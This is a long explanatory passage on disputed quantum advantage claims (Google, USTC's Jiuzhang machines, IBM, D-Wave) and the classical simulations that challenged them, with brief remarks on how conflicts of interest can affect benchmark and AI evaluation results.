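Soon after Google's announcement, Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, gave a reason to think that no efficient classical program could match the score. Their proof depends on an assumption about a simpler problem, estimating the probability that a random circuit returns one particular string, such as all zeros. They assumed that no efficient program can do even slightly better than always answering 1/2^n, and showed that no efficient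 program could then achieve high scores either.

Barak and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first program to target the score directly. It works like the program in the second row of the table. In a shallow circuit, each output digit depends on only a few of the starting qubits, so a classical computer can calculate the probability that the digit is 0. The program does this for several digits that depend on separate groups of qubits, picks those digits with the calculated probabilities, and chooses the rest at random. Its average score is guaranteed to be above zero, but the guaranteed minimum shrinks by a factor of 15 with each layer. At Sycamore's 20 layers, each calculated digit would add only about 3 × 10^−24 to that minimum. Barak and colleagues acknowledged that the program fell short of Google's experiment, but their work showed that getting a score and simulating a circuit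 are different problems.

A year later, Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021) described a stronger program in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*. It omits the gates between the two halves of the chip and simulates each half exactly, which for Sycamore means at most 27 qubits at a time. It then keeps only the strings it calculates to be most likely, which raised the score by several orders of magnitude. The program ran in about a second on a single graphics processor. The classical cluster that overtook Sycamore in 2024 relied on a similar selection.

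| Experiment | Quantum score | Quantum time | Program's score | Program's time | Share of quantum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 53 qubits, 20 layers | 0.00224 | 10 minutes | 0.000185 | 0.6 seconds | 8% |
| USTC, 56 qubits, 20 layers | 0.000662 | 1.2 hours | 0.0000818 | 0.6 seconds | 12% |
| USTC, 60 qubits, 24 layers | 0.000366 | 4.2 hours | 0.00000775 | 1.5 seconds | 2% |

Cutting the circuit in two ruins the fidelity but lowers the score much less. If two separate systems each have a fidelity of 0.01 and a score of 0.01, their combined fidelity is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, because fidelities multiply. Their combined score is 1.01 × 1.01 − 1, or about 0.02, because small scores roughly add. The program's errors also all lie along the cut, where they overlap and partly cancel out, so they lower the score less than a similar amount of error spread across the circuit, as in a real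 machine.

The program never matched a quantum machine on the actual experiments. Its scores are averages over many random circuits, and Gao and colleagues expected the spread to be about as large as the average. They also had to alter the single-qubit gates slightly. They put more weight on the finding that if engineers add qubits without reducing the error rate, the quantum score falls, while the program's score generally holds steady or improves. The program also undercut at least a modified form of Aaronson and Gunn's assumption, because it estimates output probabilities better than assuming that every output is equally likely.

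But engineers did reduce the error rate. Hangleiter compares how quickly classical programs and quantum machines lose their scores as circuits get deeper. In this comparison, the program of Gao and colleagues loses between 33 and 39 per cent of its score with each extra layer, while the Google and USTC machines lose between 18 and 33 per cent. The gap is narrow, and whether it lasts depends on how much better such programs can get. Hangleiter conjectures that no efficient classical program can pass a certain limit, but nobody has proved it.

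Theorists have also found that the score is a reliable guide to fidelity only when the error rate per qubit and layer, multiplied by the number of qubits, is below a threshold that depends on the circuit's design. Above the threshold, the score can stay fairly high while the fidelity collapses, and programs like Gao's exploit this. Nobody had described the threshold in 2019. According to Hangleiter, Google's experiment that year was right at it, and the later experiments are below it.

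Researchers proposed a variant of the score for a different kind of circuit, but *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking* (2024) showed that a classical program can match the variant too when the experiment is very noisy.

*A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (Aharonov, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that imitates a noisy quantum machine's output instead of exploiting the score. The imitation is so close that no statistical test could reliably tell the two outputs apart. The program treats the probability of each string as a sum over many "paths" through the circuit. Noise shrinks a path's contribution a little for every qubit it involves at every layer, so paths that involve many qubits contribute little, and the program adds up only the others. Its running time grows as a power of the number of qubits rather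 than exponentially.

However, that power is on the order of one divided by the error per gate, so an error rate of 0.5% gives an exponent of about 200. Aharonov and colleagues call the program impractical and say that it does not address the actual experiments. They proved that if the error per gate stays constant as machines grow, sampling from random circuits of this kind cannot give a lasting exponential advantage. Schuster, Yin and colleagues (2024) later extended this approach to noisy circuits in general, for typical inputs, in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits*. Hangleiter replies that the error per gate has fallen faster than the number of qubits has risen, and that error correction should eventually continue the trend.

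### Sampling with light

Gaussian boson sampling uses photons in place of qubits. The machine sends pulses of "squeezed" light, in which photons come in pairs, through a network of beam splitters. Detectors at the network's exits, called modes, record where the photons come out, and each record is a sample. For an ideal machine, the probability of each record depends on a hafnian, a sum with one term for every way of pairing the detected photons. Four photons have 3 pairings, ten have 945, and twenty have about 655 million. No known method computes large hafnians efficiently.

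USTC built a series of these machines, all named Jiuzhang, and the Canadian company Xanadu built one called Borealis. Like Google, both teams estimated that classical computers would take vastly longer to do the same task. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Boson Sampling with Pseudo-Photon-Number-Resolving Detectors and Quantum Computational Advantage*, estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 600 years to produce one ideal sample by exact methods, while Jiuzhang 3.0 took 1.27 microseconds. But Jiuzhang 3.0's own samples were not ideal, so a classical program could match it without producing ideal samples.

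| Machine | Announced | Most photons detected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiuzhang 1.0 | December 2020 | 76 | Weakly refuted |
| Jiuzhang 2.0 | June 2021 | 113 | Weakly refuted |
| Borealis | June 2022 | 219 | Weakly refuted |
| Jiuzhang 3.0 | April 2023 | 255 | Weakly refuted |
| Jiuzhang 4.0 | August 2025 | 3,050 | Largest runs not simulated |

The first four verdicts are LaRose's. Hangleiter goes slightly further, saying that classical programs have simulated every boson sampling experiment except the latest.

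Gaussian boson sampling has no single score equivalent to cross-entropy for random circuits, so the teams used a set of tests. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) apply three of them to Jiuzhang 4.0 in *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling*. They compare the distribution of photon counts, and how often pairs or triples of detectors fire together, with theoretical predictions. They also calculate whether the samples are more probable under the theory of their machine than under a classical model of the light, though they can do this only for parts of the machine.

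Two of these tests compare the machine with particular classical models, so passing them rules out only those models. In 2021, Benjamin Villalonga and colleagues, some from the Sycamore team, wrote a "greedy" program that reproduces only the statistics of small groups of detectors. The Borealis team acknowledged that classical programs of this sort could produce samples closer to the ideal distribution than those from the earlier photonic machines.

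The more damaging result made use of lost photons. Jiuzhang 2.0 delivered and detected 54 per cent of its photons, and Borealis 32 per cent. Physicists had long suspected that such losses made the task easier to simulate. Changhun Oh and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature Physics*, showed how to take advantage of them. Their program works in three steps:

1. It splits the mathematical description of the light into a quantum part and a classical part. The classical part amounts to random shifts, which are easy to simulate.
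2. It represents the quantum part, which contains far fewer photons than the machine's output, as a chain-shaped tensor network. Bigger tables in the chain make the result more accurate.
3. It draws samples from the chain and adds the random shifts.

The quantum part can contain surprisingly little light. *Efficient simulation of low-entanglement bosonic Gaussian states in polynomial time* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calculates an effective number of about five photons for the hardest setting of Jiuzhang 2.0, which had detected as many as 113 photons at once.

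The University of Chicago, where several of the program's authors worked, reports that the simulation outperformed some of the leading experiments on various benchmarks and came close to the ideal distribution. This program seems to have done the actual task better than the hardware, whereas the program of Gao and colleagues got its score with samples of very low fidelity. Bill Fefferman, one of the simulation's authors, called the result "not a failure of quantum computing" but a chance to understand it better. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2020), the team behind the first Jiuzhang, had already written in *Quantum computational advantage using photons* that establishing an advantage would take a long competition between faster simulations and better quantum devices.

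### Jiuzhang 4.0 and the first reply

USTC designed its next machine, Jiuzhang 4.0, with this program in mind. It feeds up to 1,024 pulses of squeezed light into a network with 8,176 modes. Its overall efficiency is 51 per cent, slightly below that of Jiuzhang 2.0, so it still loses about half its light. But its size makes it harder to simulate. If the share of surviving light stays the same while the number of pulses grows, the quantum part grows too, and the tables in the tensor network soon become unmanageable. The effective number of photons was about 7 with 64 pulses, about 29 with 256, and 113.5 in the hardest runs with 1,024.

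Liu, Su and colleagues ran the rival program on their own data. For the smallest set, they measured how far the correlations between pairs of detectors differed from theory, with zero being a perfect match. The program's error was 0.34 and the machine's was 0.02. On the middle set, the program did worse than a simple classical model of the light. They could not run it on the largest set. Tables as big as the largest in the other two tests would have lost 99.99 per cent of the quantum information, and building them would have taken more than two million years on 100,000 graphics processors.

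They then estimated that El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, would need more than 10^42 years to build an accurate enough network, while Jiuzhang 4.0 takes 25.6 microseconds per sample. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, USTC's *Chinese scientists develop "Jiuzhang 4.0," setting new world record in quantum computing* (2026) reported that Jiuzhang 4.0 was more than 10^54 times as fast as the most powerful supercomputer.

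The estimate of 10^42 years calls for the same caution as Google's estimate of 10,000 years. The team measured the program's accuracy for tables up to size 200,000, fitted a curve, and extended it to size 8 × 10^21, about 40 quadrillion times larger. The estimate also covers only one program. The paper makes a good case that this program cannot reproduce the largest runs, and it rules out several other known ones, but it can't rule out programs that nobody has written.

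In December 2025, Liu, Jin and colleagues challenged part of the estimate by publishing a way to build the tensor network without calculating any hafnians. For Jiuzhang 2.0, a laptop using this method produced the hardest table in the chain in about a minute, while the earlier method took 9.5 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. In USTC's formula, the hafnians contribute a factor of 2 to the power of half the effective photon number, or about 10^17 for the hardest runs. Removing that factor would cut 10^42 years to something like 10^25, before counting the new method's own computing time. The reduction would make no practical difference, because the size of the tables accounts for most of the remaining time.

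Liu, Jin and colleagues think the smallest set of runs may be within reach. They estimate that ten million samples would take about ten days on several thousand linked computers, but they haven't tried it. They describe the two larger sets as beyond their current method, so the claim for the largest runs stands for now.

### Honest experimenters and adversaries

Gao and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the "benign" setting, everyone accepts that a real quantum machine ran the circuit, and the score measures how well it did so, provided that the errors are small, independent and spread evenly. The team can check all of these conditions. In the "adversarial" setting, the samples could have come from any program. The conditions that tied the score to fidelity no longer hold, because a program can place its errors where they lower the score least.

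Hangleiter's defence of quantum advantage rests mainly on the benign setting. The teams measured the errors of individual gates, then of gates running together, then of larger circuits, and the scores matched the predictions based on those errors. Hangleiter considers this the same kind of evidence as that for the Higgs boson or gravitational waves, which also depends on models of the equipment and a great deal of data processing. Hangleiter's favourite comparison is with the 1980s tests of quantum entanglement, which left loopholes that physicists closed only later. Few people now think those early results were wrong.

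This defence requires a more careful definition of the task. Hangleiter proposes that the sampler must sample from a quantum state with at least a given fidelity, and must use the same state whatever measurement someone chooses. Without the second condition, a random guesser would pass, because for a typical random circuit there is a state with a fidelity of about 79 per cent that gives completely random strings under the standard measurement.

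In 2019, Google's team defined the task differently, as sampling the circuit's output with a score high enough that matching it classically would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Hangleiter accepts that the definition was adjusted afterwards, but argues that people should judge the experiments by what the field has since learned. That seems reasonable for deciding what Sycamore did, but it would be harder to accept in a contract or a law, where the parties need to know beforehand what counts.

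The adversarial setting matters once somebody pays for the result. A customer who rents a quantum computer over the internet sees only strings of digits, and a dishonest supplier could save money by generating them classically. One proposed use of random circuit sampling is to produce numbers that the buyer can trust to be random, which is pointless if the supplier can fake the score. The customer can't inspect the gates and so lacks the evidence that satisfies a physicist. Some newer experiments build checks into the circuits themselves.

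If a test score triggered legal duties for an AI model, someone would have a reason to influence the result, as in the quantum case. But while a quantum team gains from a high score, an AI developer may gain from one just below the threshold. This is an inference from the quantum case, but it suggests that regulators should ask whether a test stays reliable when the developer wants a particular result, even if researchers have found it reliable in their own work.

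## IBM's 2023 and D-Wave's 2025 claims about simulating magnets

Random circuits and photon networks produce samples that almost nobody needs. IBM, in June 2023, and D-Wave, a company that builds a specialised kind of quantum computer, in March 2025, instead announced results on a physics question, how a large group of tiny magnets changes over time. Other physicists reproduced IBM's results on ordinary computers within weeks, some of them on a laptop. They have since reproduced much of D-Wave's work too, but they and D-Wave disagree about how much of it a classical computer has to match.

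Both experiments simulated the Ising model, a standard description of magnetism. Each magnet, or spin, points up or down, and linked spins push each other to point the same way or opposite ways. A sideways magnetic field puts each spin into a blend of up and down, which makes the problem quantum. A quantum computer can simulate the model with one qubit per spin.

### IBM's utility experiment

IBM's team ran the model on Eagle, a processor with 127 qubits, in circuits up to 60 layers deep. To reduce the effect of errors, they measured the results at several noise levels and extrapolated to zero noise. For some settings they could check the corrected results against exact answers. *A Moving Target for Quantum Advantage* (Schirber, 2024) reports that the quantum results were more accurate than approximate simulations that colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran on a supercomputer.

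IBM called this result "utility". Abhinav Kandala, a member of the team, defined it as accurately solving a problem that classical computers cannot solve exactly. That is easier to reach than quantum advantage, because most classical simulations of large quantum systems are approximate. A machine could have utility in this sense even if an approximate classical program gave better answers in less time. LaRose nevertheless counts the experiment as an advantage claim and cites five papers as refuting it.

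The first replies appeared the same month. Tindall, Fishman and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment*, built a tensor network with the same layout as IBM's chip. A complete description of 127 qubits takes about 10^38 numbers, but the team neglected some of the entanglement and needed no more than about a billion. Their results were more accurate than the quantum processor's, and Tindall told Schirber that some of the simulations could run on a mobile phone. *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing* (2023) describes a different method, which starts from the quantity IBM measured, works backwards through the circuit, and drops terms too small to matter. By September, Patra and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors*, had simulated the same model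 on the layouts of IBM's 433-qubit and 1,121-qubit chips.

IBM's comparison had covered only a few of the available classical methods, including a chain-shaped tensor network. When a chain winds through a two-dimensional chip, neighbouring qubits on the chip can end up far apart along the chain, and every link between them has to carry their entanglement. Tindall pointed out that the Berkeley team hadn't designed its networks to match the chip.

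The deeper weakness was that the problem was new. People have good reason to think that factoring large numbers is hard, because mathematicians have spent decades looking for a fast method. The larger random circuits have also resisted several years of attempts to simulate them. Nobody outside IBM's collaboration had yet tried to simulate this experiment, so the failure of a few methods was weak evidence that it was hard. By analogy, a low score on a new AI test may be weak evidence that AI systems can't do the task if few people have tried to get a high score.

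Kandala welcomed the simulations as "exactly the kind of response we were hoping for". Michael Lubasch of Quantinuum noted that Tindall's program suits this type of Ising problem and can't simulate everything a quantum computer can do.

### D-Wave's experiment

D-Wave's machines, called annealers, do not run a sequence of gates. They work like this:

1. The user chooses which qubits to link and sets the strength of each link. In this experiment the strengths were random, with some links favouring spins that match and others favouring spins that differ. No arrangement of ups and downs satisfies every link, and physicists call such a system a spin glass.
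2. The machine starts with a strong sideways field, which puts every qubit into an equal blend of up and down.
3. It turns the field down and the links up. This is the anneal, and here it lasted from 7 to 40 nanoseconds.
4. It measures all the qubits, which gives one string of ups and downs, and starts again. It can do this at least a thousand times a second.

The task was to return each string about as often as quantum mechanics predicts for an anneal of that length. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) described the work in a preprint, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, and *Science* published the final version in March 2025. They used two processors, which had 5,627 and 1,222 qubits, according to *Quantum Advantage*. The smaller one, which was newer and more accurate, produced the main results.

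The team tested four kinds of lattice, meaning four patterns of links:

| Lattice | Pattern of links | Most qubits in the preprint's large-scale test |
|---|---|---|
| Square | A flat grid rolled into a cylinder | 324 |
| Cubic | A three-dimensional grid with a pair of qubits at each point | 432 |
| Diamond | The arrangement of carbon atoms in a diamond | 567 |
| Biclique | Two groups of qubit pairs, with every pair in one group linked to every pair in the other | 96 |

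To measure accuracy, they used correlations. The correlation c of two spins is 1 if they always match, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they have no tendency either way. If c* is the correct value, the error over all pairs of spins is

error = √( Σ(c − c*)² / Σ(c*)² ).

A perfect simulation has an error of 0, and a program that outputs zero for every pair has an error of 1. The team could calculate the correct values for small lattices with chain-shaped tensor networks on two supercomputers. The machine's error was typically around 5 per cent.

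Nobody could calculate correct values for the largest lattices, so the evidence there was indirect. During the anneal, the spins pass from a disordered state into a frozen, glassy one. Theory predicts that spins coordinate over longer distances when the anneal is longer, and a single number, the Kibble–Zurek exponent, describes how that distance grows. The exponents the team extracted from the machine's output agreed with theory or earlier estimates for all four lattices.

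### The estimate of nearly a million years

King and colleagues based their estimate of the classical running time on the chain-shaped networks. For each small lattice, they found how large the tables in the chain had to be to match the machine's error. That size grew exponentially with the area of the cut that divides the lattice in two. They extended this trend to the largest lattices and used the resulting table sizes to estimate the running time. The time grows with the number of qubits and the cube of the table size, so doubling the table size multiplies the time by eight.

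According to the preprint, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would need millions of years per problem. D-Wave says the figure in the *Science* version is nearly a million years. The calculation would also need more than Frontier's 700 petabytes of storage and more electricity than the world uses in a year.

Like Google's 10,000 years, this estimate was an extrapolation for one method. The team had also tried tensor networks shaped like the lattice and neural networks trained to represent the quantum state. Neither worked well for 20-nanosecond anneals, even on an 8 × 8 square lattice, and the team could not extract a reliable trend from either. The team had searched more thoroughly than IBM, and other researchers had a year to respond to the preprint before *Science* published the paper. But the estimate still depended on nobody finding a better way to use those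 other methods.

In the week D-Wave's paper was published, two groups reported that they had done similar simulations on classical computers. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025), from EPFL in Switzerland, describes a method that represents the amplitudes with a formula containing adjustable numbers. At each moment of the anneal, a program adjusts these numbers so that the formula follows the laws of quantum mechanics as closely as it can. Mauron and Carleo simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 qubits for 7-nanosecond anneals, and argued that the computation grows only as a power of the number of qubits. The other group included Tindall and three more physicists who had worked on the reply to IBM. Scientific American reported that this group did similar calculations to D-Wave's in two hours on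 an ordinary laptop.

Independent experts were divided. Frank Verstraete of the University of Cambridge told Physics World that D-Wave had a history of overselling but now seemed to be doing something nobody else could reproduce (*D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage, but some physicists are not convinced*). He also thought the company had chosen the problem purely because it was hard for classical computers, which undercuts D-Wave's claim to have moved on from artificial tasks. Daniel Lidar of the University of Southern California, who had collaborated with D-Wave, called the work "quite the breakthrough".

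### Belief propagation on a tensor network

In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) used one table of numbers for each qubit, or for each pair of qubits on the cubic lattice, and linked the tables in the same pattern as the lattice. They simulated the anneal in steps of 0.01 nanoseconds, so a 20-nanosecond anneal takes 2,000 steps. Each step entangles linked qubits further and makes the tables grow, so the program has to trim them. Trimming them safely requires calculating how much each entry matters to the rest of the network, which is intractable to do exactly for a large network with many loops.

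Belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s, gives an approximate answer:

1. The program assigns two small tables, called messages, to every link, one for each direction. A message is a compressed description of the part of the network behind it.
2. To update the message from table A to table B, the program combines A with the messages that reach it from all its other neighbours.
3. It repeats this across the whole network until the messages stop changing.
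4. It uses the two messages on each link to decide which entries to drop.

The messages are exact if the network branches like a tree, because each one then describes a separate part of it. In a loop, information can travel around and return, and the program treats it as new. This causes little error when the loops are long or the correlations are short. IBM's chip suited the method well because its shortest loops contain 12 qubits. D-Wave's lattices have much shorter loops, and belief propagation alone was not accurate enough to calculate the final correlations. Tindall and colleagues therefore added corrections for the smallest loops, then for larger ones. For the cylinder, they used a variant that handles a whole column of qubits at a time.

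For an anneal of fixed length, the computation grows in proportion to the number of qubits, but exponentially with the number of neighbours each table has. If χ is the size of each link and every table has z neighbours, one round of messages takes roughly χ^(z+1) operations per table. With χ = 8, as in the cubic simulations, six neighbours require 8^7, or about two million, operations. In a biclique with 16 tables on each side, every table has 16 neighbours, which would require 8^17, or about two quadrillion. That is why the team simulated the first three lattices and left out the fourth.

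The classical simulations had lower errors than D-Wave's machine on cylinders and diamond lattices, and about the same errors on cubic lattices of 36 and 54 qubits. They also covered a 192-qubit diamond lattice, which was too big for an independent reference calculation. As a check, this simulation was repeated with larger tables and more loop corrections, which changed the 18,336 correlations by only about 2 per cent. The largest simulated diamond lattice had 900 qubits, more than D-Wave's 567, but was run only for anneals of up to 15 nanoseconds. The timing tests on diamond lattices used eight cores of a single processor and one graphics card.

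*Science* published this work on 21 May 2026. The Simons Foundation (2026), whose Flatiron Institute collaborated on the research with physicists at Boston University, announced it under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy'*.

### D-Wave's reply

D-Wave (2026) responded five days later, in a statement filed with the US financial regulator, that its result stood. Most of its objections came from a detailed comment on the Flatiron work that King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) had posted in April 2025:

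- The challengers had not simulated bicliques at all.
- On cubic lattices they had stopped at 54 qubits. D-Wave had gone to 432 in its paper, and after the challenge it extended the experiment to 3,367 on a newer processor.
- They had used only finely graded link strengths, in steps of 1/128 between −1 and 1. D-Wave had also used strengths of exactly −1 or 1, which make correlations spread faster.
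- Their anneals lasted up to 20 nanoseconds, while some of D-Wave's lasted 40.
- They had calculated correlations between pairs of spins. D-Wave had also reported the Binder cumulant, a statistic that involves groups of four spins, and its machine produces full samples from which a user can calculate other quantities.

In the comment, King and colleagues estimate how long the missing statistic would take to compute. One pair correlation on a 50-qubit diamond lattice took 15.5 seconds of processor time. A 567-qubit lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four, and D-Wave had averaged over 300 such lattices, so at the same rate the calculation would take more than 600,000 years on one processor. King and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods may exist. Their estimate has the same weakness as the estimate of a million years on Frontier, because both multiply the time of one known procedure.

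*Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (Nocera, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger case by testing the rival program. In those tests, the program's errors grew quickly with longer anneals and with link strengths of −1 or 1. In the hardest cases, it did worse than random guessing, and the loop corrections made the results less accurate.

They also tested a prediction. Tindall and colleagues had expected their errors on cubic lattices to shrink beyond 54 qubits, because the shortest loops would then contain four sites instead of three. No correct values were available for the next size, 128 qubits, so Nocera and colleagues used D-Wave's machine as the reference. If the two methods make independent errors, then

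(difference between them)² ≈ (machine's error)² + (program's error)².

They measured the difference, assumed that the machine was as accurate at 128 qubits as at 54, and solved for the program's error. The error had not shrunk for either kind of link strength, and it had grown for strengths of −1 or 1. The formula had given the right answers on average at 54 qubits, where they could check it, and the program's errors in the hardest cases were far larger than any plausible error in the machine. Both facts support using the disputed machine to judge the program, though doing so may seem circular.

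### The bicliques and the four-spin statistic

Dries Sels, who co-wrote the Flatiron paper, answered two of D-Wave's objections in June 2026 in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*. Sels replaced each quantum spin with an ordinary rotating arrow. The program picks random starting directions that reproduce the initial quantum uncertainty, simulates how the arrows turn one another, and averages over many runs. This method ignores much of the quantum behaviour, but it becomes more accurate when many other spins act on each spin at once, as in a biclique.

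Sels calculated the Binder cumulant for bicliques of up to 64 spins and anneals of up to 40 nanoseconds. The resulting exponent was 5.96, compared with a theoretical value of 6. On bicliques of up to 16 spins, where exact answers were available, Sels's program reproduced the differences between random sets of links, with a mismatch of a few per cent for the longest anneals. The computation is small enough to run for tens of thousands of spins.

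But Sels simulated bicliques of single spins, whereas D-Wave's had a pair of qubits at each point. Sels considers the pairs a result of how D-Wave fits the problem onto its chip, not part of the problem, and says they would be easy to include. Sels also did not report the pair-by-pair error that D-Wave had used to compare methods. An average over many pairs can be right even if the individual correlations are less accurate.

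In September, Wiersema, a co-author of D-Wave's paper who was by then at the Flatiron Institute, published a more direct comparison. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) refined the Swiss group's approach and applied it to all four lattices, using D-Wave's qubit pairs and error measure. For anneals of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, the errors were close to the machine's on the small lattices where correct values exist, though the program did poorly on the larger of the cubic ones.

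Wiersema also simulated a 72-qubit biclique. No correct values were available, so the results could only be compared with those from D-Wave's machine, and the two sets differed by about 7.6 per cent. If each had an independent error of 5 per cent, the formula above gives an expected difference of about 7 per cent. So the two may have been equally accurate, but the comparison can't show which was closer to the correct values.

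These simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, while D-Wave's machine takes seconds. The computation in the slowest step grows with the sixth power of the number of spins, so doubling the spins multiplies it by 64. Wiersema thinks the largest of D-Wave's problems would still require too much computation to be practical for this program. The study also leaves out link strengths of −1 or 1. Wiersema concludes that the results "sharpen, rather than settle" the question of quantum advantage.

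### What would count as the same task

D-Wave's team had said in its 2024 preprint that, to rival the machine, a classical simulation would have to match its accuracy on every model at the sizes where correct values exist, and also reproduce the details of the large-scale behaviour up to the largest sizes that experiments can reach. No published simulation has done all of this, so by that standard D-Wave's claim stands, as the company says.

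The conditions are demanding, though, and the second can become harder to meet whenever D-Wave builds a bigger processor. They also treat the whole set of experiments as one task, but a physicist who wants to know how a diamond lattice behaves after a 7-nanosecond anneal can now get a more accurate answer from a classical computer, whether or not classical methods can also simulate bicliques. King and colleagues reply that they never claimed an advantage for two-dimensional lattices and that they regarded 7-nanosecond anneals as vulnerable to such classical methods. On their account, the classical work has narrowed the range of problems on which the machine is ahead.

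The two sides also measure success differently. Tindall and colleagues emphasised accuracy and modest hardware. If advantage means greater speed, as it does in LaRose's review, a laptop that takes two hours does not beat a quantum machine that takes minutes, although much faster classical computers exist. The definition of advantage also determines whether a slower but more accurate program, or one that calculates an average without producing samples, refutes D-Wave's claim.

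King and colleagues add that it would be easy to design new lattices with many short loops, on which the Flatiron program would fail. That is probably true, but other physicists could then look for programs suited to those lattices, as Sels did for bicliques.

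## Public testing of advantage claims and the 2026 results

Researchers tested the earlier claims without a common procedure, and since 2025 the field has tried to organise this testing. IBM and several partners opened a public list where anyone can post a claim or try to beat one, and some quantum teams designed experiments with built-in accuracy checks. IBM put its largest claims through this process in July 2026. By late November, classical programs had matched IBM's original sampling circuits, but not a revised one or Google's main 2025 result.

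### Why different groups should run each side

A claim of quantum advantage compares the computing resources that quantum and classical methods need, so it is convincing only if someone has worked hard to reduce both. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (Kapit, Love and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extremely difficult for a single group. The physicist Peter Love, who wrote that part of the report, adds that a team that builds quantum computers has little reason to work hard on a classical program that would make its machine look unnecessary. He calls the problem "inherently adversarial" and concludes that different groups should run the quantum and classical sides.

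Love does not discuss AI, but an AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities may have a similar conflict of interest, since it can gain from a low score.

Love also proposes registered reports, a practice from fields that have struggled to reproduce their results. A quantum team would publish its target calculation and method before running the experiment. Classical groups could start on the problem immediately, and if they found it easy, the quantum team could pick a harder one before putting effort into the experiment. Agreeing on the target beforehand might also have prevented some of the argument between D-Wave and its critics about what counted as the same task.

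Love also suggests a market in which a security pays one dollar if somebody solves a given problem by a given date. A low price would mean traders think the problem is hard, and anyone who knew how to solve it could buy the security cheaply, solve the problem and collect the dollar. The market would need a trusted source of problems, since a dishonest supplier could plant a solution in advance.

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

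The Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website launched in November 2025, lists quantum and classical results for the same problems side by side. IBM helps to run it. Contributors include the Flatiron Institute, some of whose physicists challenged D-Wave's supremacy claim, and the quantum software companies Algorithmiq and BlueQubit.

Its rules resemble those that Lanes, Beji and colleagues (2025), from IBM and the French quantum company Pasqal, had proposed in *A framework for quantum advantage*. The rules require that someone can rigorously validate the quantum computer's output, and that the machine beats classical computing alone on efficiency, cost or accuracy. This is stricter than a definition based only on speed, because a fast answer nobody can validate doesn't count, but looser in that a slower machine could qualify by being cheaper or more accurate.

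The tracker has three categories, each with its own way of judging an answer:

- **Classically verifiable problems** have answers that an ordinary computer can check quickly, such as the factors of a large number.
- **Observable estimations** ask for the average value of some measurable quantity, such as a material's magnetisation. Entrants must supply error bars with a mathematical proof behind them.
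- **Variational problems** include finding the lowest energy of a molecule. A valid method can only give an energy at or above the true one, so the lowest answer wins even if nobody knows the exact value.

Each entry lists the method, the circuit, the result, the running time, the hardware and the institution. Entrants can use circuits from the site or bring their own. The site lists entries as "candidates", and anyone can submit a better classical result at any time. Lanes and colleagues likewise want every claim treated as a falsifiable hypothesis until researchers have had enough opportunity to challenge it with classical methods. Hangleiter points out that any such standard is vague, because it depends on how long people get to try.

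The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Observable estimations* page requires provable confidence intervals, but none of the 14 quantum and classical results listed in an early version of the page had them.

IBM is in an awkward position because it co-wrote the framework, helps run the tracker and submits claims to it. The framework dismisses several earlier random-circuit experiments as "unsubstantiated" because nobody could certify their output. It also names error detection as a promising remedy, and IBM used that technique for its own sampling claim a year later. A competitor could reasonably object. The main protection is that the circuits and results are public, so a classical-computing group can show that a claim is wrong without IBM's agreement.

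### Peaked circuits

One of the first exchanges on the tracker concerned peaked circuits, which Scott Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang proposed in 2024 to make random circuit sampling easier to check. A peaked circuit looks random, but one output string is far more likely than any other, and the designer knows which. If that string has a probability of 10 per cent, an error-free quantum computer returns it about 100 times in 1,000 runs, whereas 1,000 runs of an ordinary random circuit on 50 qubits would almost never produce the same string twice.

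IBM's post *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes what happened next. In October 2025, BlueQubit reported that a Quantinuum machine had found the peak of one such circuit in about two hours. BlueQubit's classical program could not finish, and the company extrapolated the program's running time to 3.2 million years. In November, IBM's processor found the peak of a version with roughly 4,000 two-qubit gates, apparently faster than BlueQubit's classical methods could. Within days, IBM researchers had written a classical program that was faster than the processor. In December, better-calibrated hardware ran a version with 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, and the estimated running time for the classical programs rose to almost four months.

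By February 2026, new classical methods could solve BlueQubit's circuits in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour. David Kremer and Nicolas Dupuis solved the circuits behind the original claim in about an hour on a single GPU, which is about 28 billion times shorter than 3.2 million years.

BlueQubit had extrapolated its estimate from the running time of one classical method, as Google had with its figure of 10,000 years. Peaked circuits also have a weakness that ordinary random circuits lack. Lanes and colleagues had warned that a classical program might detect the peak without simulating the full circuit.

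The entries for the 4,000-gate circuit on Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Classically verifiable problems* page show IBM on both sides:

| Entrant | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Quantum processor, then classical processing | 633 + 197 seconds |
| BlueQubit | Classical, one GPU | 2,400 seconds |
| IBM | Classical, one GPU | 38 seconds |

IBM's fastest classical run took less than a twentieth as long as its quantum entry. The company was evidently willing to publish results unfavorable to its own hardware, which counts against the simplest version of Love's worry about motives.

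### IBM's sampling circuits

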